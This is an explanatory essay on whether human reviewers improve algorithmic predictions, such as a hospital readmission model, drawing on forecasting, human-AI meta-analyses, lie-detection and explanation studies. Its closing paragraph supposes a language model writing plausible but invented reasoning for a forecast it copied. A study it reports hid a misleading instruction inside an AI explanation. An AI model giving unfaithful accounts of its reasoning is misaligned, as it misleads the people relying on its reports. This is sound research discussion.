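Organisations often rely on a human reviewer to catch wrong predictions. If the 30% predicted for the patient is wrong, they expect a doctor or nurse to notice and overrule it. Review helps only if reviewers overrule wrong predictions often enough to make up for the right ones they overrule by mistake.

### The case for letting people override a number

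In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. He generally favoured the formulas but gave a classic example of when anyone should overrule one. Suppose a formula gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but the reviewer knows that he has just broken his leg. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare, but this one is enough to rule out the trip.

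The ward sister might know something similar about the patient with the 30% risk. For example, the patient may be going straight to a rehabilitation clinic with doctors on site, which isn't in the record the model uses. She would then be much less likely to need the hospital, and a nurse who visited her flat would not find her there.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) calls such facts "overruling evidence" and argues that they should be able to reverse an automated decision. It appeals to a general result in decision theory that free information never makes decisions worse on average for someone who uses it correctly. But using it correctly is hard. The ward sister has no table showing how often patients at rehabilitation clinics come back, so she has to judge how much the fact matters.

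A reviewer who catches every case where a decisive fact makes the model wrong can still make decisions worse overall by also overriding it on hunches. Suppose the model's recommendation is right in 80% of ordinary cases, and 10 of 1,000 patients have a decisive fact that makes it wrong. Overriding those 10 gains 10 correct decisions. If the reviewer also overrides 50 ordinary cases on hunches unrelated to the outcome, that corrects 10 mistakes and creates 40. The reviewer ends up with 20 fewer correct decisions than the model alone. About 17 of these baseless overrides would be enough to cancel the gain from the 10 good ones.

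### Adjustments to sales forecasts

Companies that forecast sales can test how well reviewers catch wrong predictions by comparing the software's forecast, the planner's adjusted forecast and the eventual sales. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In three of the four, the planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average.

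Larger adjustments tended to improve forecasts more, while small ones often made them worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and they were more often in the wrong direction, meaning planners should have lowered the forecast instead. The researchers took this as a sign of optimism.

The results for size fit Meehl's example well. A planner who doubles a forecast probably knows about a promotion, while one who adds 3% may only be tinkering. An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), reports that the three manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their monthly forecasts, while the retailer changed 8% of its weekly forecasts for one group of products and 14% for another. It is unlikely that exceptional events affected 92% of a company's forecasts.

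The same paper cites experiments in which people adjusted forecasts without any extra information, apparently because they saw patterns in random variation. In one, they kept adjusting even though a display showed that the adjustments were costing them money. When people had reliable information about a specific event, their adjustments usually helped.

Planners learn within weeks whether they were right, and many know things about their customers that no software does. A doctor who overrides a predicted readmission risk may never hear what happened to the patient, so her overrides could easily be worse than the planners'. The results for direction are also a reason to check reviewers' motives. For example, a manager who is short of nurses has a reason to decide that a 30% risk estimate is too high.

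### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI system performed separately and together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person saw the AI's answer and made the final decision, much as a reviewer does.

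The table gives the average differences in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). A negative figure means that the combination did worse than its comparison.

| Combination compared with | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
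| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for choices between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

AI helped people, but on average the two together did worse than whichever was better alone. People improved the results when they were better judges than the AI, and made them worse when they weren't. Results varied widely between experiments, so a hospital can't use the table to predict its own.

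The meta-analysis describes one set of experiments in which the same kind of participants, helped by an AI that was 73% accurate, got opposite results on two tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better if they had always accepted its answer. They classified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than they or the AI did alone. If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, someone who always knew which to believe would have scored about 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. That seems likely, and it means that reviewers are least useful as a safeguard when a model predicts better than an organisation's staff, which is when the organisation most wants to use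 one.

The comparison with "the better of the two" is a little harsh. A hospital has to choose before it knows which is better, and picking the winner after seeing both results favors whichever was luckier. But luck alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of half a standard deviation where the AI was better.

The same team has since repeated the exercise for generative AI, with an almost entirely different set of studies and much the same results. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report 1,955 comparisons with people alone, from 420 papers, and again find that AI helped (+0.53). Only 171 of the comparisons also tested the AI alone, and in those, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35). AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures should be read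 with some caution. The project also excludes simple predictive models like the hospital's.

### An experiment on detecting lies

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), Loconte, Monaro and colleagues studied people reviewing individual verdicts. Their 373 participants each read ten short accounts of events such as an operation or a car accident. For each account, a fictitious AI lie detector gave a verdict on a scale from certain lie to certain truth, and the participant then gave their own on the same scale. The researchers, who knew which accounts were true, made the detector's verdicts right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other, and told participants the accuracy.

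The table shows AUROCs. Here, that is the chance that a random true account gets a more trusting rating than a random false one.

| | Detector alone | People who saw its verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong detector | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Weak detector | 0.54 | 0.57 |

People who saw the strong detector's verdicts could have reached 0.90 by copying them. Those who saw the weak detector's verdicts did not do statistically significantly better than the detector itself. Earlier research had found that people without help detect lies at about chance level, so this is another task at which reviewers were probably worse than the strong detector. The experiment had no group without a detector, so it can't show whether the weak detector did any harm.

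Participants also moved further from the detector's verdict the more confident it was, but only when it called an account a lie. The scale probably explains part of this, because someone who sees a verdict near one end has little room to move except towards the middle. The scale alone wouldn't explain why the pattern appeared only with verdicts of lying, but reluctance to accuse someone might. The participants earned nothing for accuracy and their mistakes harmed no one, so reviewers at a court or an insurer could behave differently.

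### Three ways to misuse a number

Anchoring is the tendency to estimate closer to a number one has already seen. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The typical answer was 25% when the wheel had stopped at 10 and 45% when it had stopped at 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question. Similarly, a doctor who would have put the patient's risk at 15% may say 25% after seeing the model's prediction of 30%. The hospital could then mistake her estimate for independent support for the prediction.

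Over-reliance means following a wrong prediction, and unwarranted rejection means overruling a correct one. Both probably occurred in the lie-detection experiment. People's ratings were much better with the strong detector than with the weak one, so the verdicts clearly influenced them, but they still lost much of the strong detector's advantage. Those who thought they could outperform the AI deviated further from its verdicts.

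Over-reliance and unwarranted rejection need opposite remedies. Warning reviewers that the model makes mistakes may help them catch more of its errors, but it may also lead them to overrule more of its correct predictions. A hospital that counts only the errors its reviewers catch would miss the second effect.

How often people follow a prediction may also depend on what else they have seen. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) proposes three mathematical models of this. Drawing on psychology, the models assume that a judge follows risk scores more if they accompany a larger share of her cases, less if they flag many people as high risk, and less if she has seen them fail. The paper explores the consequences of these assumptions but doesn't measure how strong each effect is. In one Wisconsin trial, a single judge saw scores only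 for even-numbered cases. If she ignored the scores to treat everyone consistently, the trial would be a poor guide to what would happen once every case had a score. Similarly, if a hospital lowers its threshold for flagging patients, doctors may take each flag less seriously than before.

### Do the usual remedies work?

The best-known remedy for anchoring is to have reviewers write down their own estimate before they see the model's. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, summarise mixed evidence on this approach. One study found that deciding first improved the joint performance of people and AI. Another found that it reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but that people disliked doing it. A third found that people who decided first were less likely to agree with the AI, which helps only if the AI is often wrong.

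In one experiment, 283 people predicted whether university students would finish their degrees or drop out, then saw an AI's suggestion and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the suggestion, but this was no better than the AI's own accuracy of 73% (11 of 15 cases). Everyone in this analysis made their own prediction before seeing the AI's, so the result can't show whether predicting first helped.

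Recording doctors' estimates before they see the model's prediction also lets the hospital compare their unaided judgement with the model's on the same patients, which may be the greater benefit. The hospital can't make this comparison if doctors always see the prediction first. The 2024 meta-analysis suggests that whether reviewers should have the final say depends largely on whether they or the model perform better alone.

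A second remedy is to allow overrides only for stated reasons, such as a specific fact that the model lacks. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. It is consistent with the sales forecasts, where adjustments based on information about real events helped and small adjustments often hurt. But people can easily find reasons, so requiring one may only add paperwork. The hospital could ask reviewers to state the fact, whether the model already includes it, and whether it should raise or lower the risk, then compare the outcomes of overridden and ordinary cases. If overrides for "patient seems frail" turn out no better than chance, the hospital can stop accepting that reason.

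Limiting the size of adjustments looks less promising. Loconte and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment with a lie-detection model that was right 69% of the time. Some people could overrule the model completely, and others could adjust its verdicts only within set limits, but accuracy fell to about chance in both groups. A limit would also block the large adjustments that helped most in the sales data, while allowing the small ones.

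Reviewers could also divide the work with the model. In the 2026 meta-analysis, combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this result was exploratory and doesn't prove that the division caused the improvement. For the readmission model, the ward sister could check the patient's record for mistakes and look for broken-leg facts, while the model weighs the ordinary ones. She would then be using information the model doesn't have, instead of guessing again at a risk that the model probably estimates better.

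### Do explanations help reviewers?

Experiments give little support to the idea that reviewers are better at spotting mistakes when they know why a model produced a prediction such as 30%.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 3,800 people estimate apartment prices with help from a model. They varied the number of inputs and whether people saw how the model calculated its prediction or saw only a black box, but kept the predictions essentially the same. People who saw the workings of a model with few inputs were better at anticipating its predictions, but they didn't follow it more closely. People who saw a model's workings were also worse at correcting its large mistakes than people who saw a black box. The researchers suspected information overload, in which people busy following the arithmetic may not notice that an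 apartment is unusual.

People may also not read explanations at all. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation telling readers to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the people shown that explanation missed the instruction. It appeared in an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so they had little reason to read on. People spent longer when the AI disagreed with them. But reviewers who read the explanation only when they disagree with the model can't catch a mistake they share with it.

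*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) tests what happens when the extra information is accurate but useless. The model built for the study predicts that every Black man who graduates from law school will fail the bar exam and that every other graduate will pass. It is right 93.7% of the time, but predicting a pass for everyone would be right 94.8% of the time.

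The 83 participants each reviewed eight candidates without being told the model's rule. One group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had made the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all of that plus charts comparing the candidate with others and short profiles of similar candidates. All of this information was true, but none of it showed how the model made its predictions.

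People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. Their mistakes more often came from following the model. They also trusted it more than the group that saw least did. In that group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out the whole rule, and only three people worked out part of it.

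The study is small, its participants were members of the public, and the researchers chose the information to mislead. It doesn't show that a true explanation would have failed. A single line stating the rule would presumably have alarmed almost everyone. But a vendor could easily show similar material without intending to deceive, and a reviewer would have no simple way to tell that the charts were irrelevant.

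The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations had no significant effect, while the 2026 one found that AI helped people more when it gave an explanation. The 2026 comparison is exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. The improvement may also come from people simply following the AI more often. If the AI is better than the person, anything that persuades the person to follow it will improve the results, even an explanation that doesn't help them judge the prediction. To show that explanations help reviewers catch errors, an experiment has to measure separately what people do when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

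### An error nearby is not an error here

Even a reviewer who reads an explanation carefully may be unable to conclude much from it. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three common methods, which in the readmission case would work roughly as follows:

- A counterfactual explanation finds a very similar record that leads to a different decision. For example, the patient would have fallen below the 20% threshold if she had been a year younger.
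- LIME makes many small changes to her record, sees how the prediction responds and fits a simple equation to the results. The equation estimates whether each input pushes her risk up or down.
- An anchor is a set of facts that almost always keeps the decision the same, whatever else changes nearby. "Over 75 with two past admissions" might be one.

A doctor compares the explanation with what she knows. Suppose LIME indicates that, for patients like this one, more past admissions lower the predicted risk, and the doctor knows that more admissions mean a higher risk. Then the model must be wrong about somebody, as nearly every model is. But the 30% it gives this patient, who has had two admissions, might be right, and the 18% it would give her if she had had three might be wrong. The explanation can't show which figure is wrong.

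The other two methods have the same weakness. If two nearly identical patients should get the same decision but don't, at least one decision is wrong, but the wrong one may be the other patient's. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that all three methods have a version of this weakness, even when the reviewer's intuition is correct. Intuitions can also be wrong, as in the earlier example of a home-care programme that begins after a third admission.

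This is a good argument against reversing a decision just because its explanation looks odd. It is a weaker argument against explanations in general, because a reviewer can still use an odd explanation to decide where to look. The researchers accept this and suggest three kinds of evidence about the case itself, including overruling evidence and mistakes in the record. If a clerk entered two admissions instead of one, and the corrected record puts the patient below the threshold, anyone who trusts the model should accept the new result.

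The third kind is the disagreement between equally good models described earlier. Suppose the vendor could have built any of 20 such models, and 14 put the patient above the threshold while six put her below. Only one decision can be right given her record, so a model picked at random from the 20 has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. Unlike LIME, this gives the reviewer a minimum chance of error for her case. The actual chance could be higher, because equally good models can all share a mistake, such as the wrong base rate.

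### Readable models or proven accuracy?

Rudin wants organisations to use models that people can read, such as a short list of rules or a points score. The explanation is then the model itself, so it can't misdescribe how the model works. She argues that for ordinary records with meaningful inputs, such as age and past admissions, readable models often predict as well as complicated ones. Where they do, a black box adds secrecy or complexity without improving the predictions.

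In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues against insisting on explanations. He points out that medicine has often relied on treatments nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. They had good reason to use both because the drugs had been shown to work in patients. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so insisting on an explanation can mean rejecting something that works in favor of something that merely makes sense. London would rather ask for careful evidence that a model is accurate for a specific use.

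London and Rudin disagree less than it seems. London's argument depends on demonstrated accuracy, which the hospital can't confirm until it has outcomes for its own patients. Doctors accepted aspirin because of results in patients like those who would take it, but the vendor's counts come from a population with a much higher readmission rate. Once the hospital has local outcomes, London is right that a well-tested black box is better than a readable model that predicts worse, and Rudin is right that the hospital should take the readable model if the two predict equally well.

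Rudin's case is weaker if it depends on reviewers catching errors at the bedside, because the apartment experiments suggest that seeing a model's workings can make errors harder to catch. Simple calculations can also be hard for reviewers to anticipate. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, asked 1,250 people to predict how 25 algorithms would rank political posts. Participants did well with some that ran on large language models and badly with some that just counted words. Their accuracy depended on whether the algorithm matched a single, familiar idea that people applied in the same way. They saw only the rankings, not the code, so the study doesn't directly test readable models.

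The best time to review a readable model is probably before the hospital adopts it. A statistician and a doctor could spend a day going through every rule, which is much more realistic than asking a nurse to do it for each patient.

### What a true explanation can add

That day might reveal things that testing would miss. Suppose the model lowers the risk after a third admission because of the home-care programme at the vendor's client hospitals. The rule would look excellent in tests on those hospitals' patients. A hospital without the programme would learn from its own outcomes that something was wrong, but only after sending some of its sickest patients home without a visit. Someone changing inputs one at a time could also find the rule if they thought to try a third admission. Someone reading the model would see every rule, including those nobody had thought to test.

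A reliable list of the model's inputs also helps the ward sister with broken-leg cases, where she knows a relevant fact that the model may not have used. She can check whether the prediction already includes that fact, so she doesn't count it twice. She doesn't need the model's weights or a chart to do this.

But even a perfectly readable model shows only how it gets from the record to the 30%. Its rules would not show that the right figure for this hospital was 13%.

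A plausible explanation may not show how the model works. The bar exam screen listed grades, test scores and family income, and participants could easily use them to explain a prediction, but the model used only race and gender. Language models make this problem worse because they write fluently. A model that copied its 60% ceasefire forecast from a market price could still write three plausible paragraphs about peacekeepers and elections. Removing the peacekeepers from the question would test whether they affected the forecast, but the rest of the explanation could still be invented.
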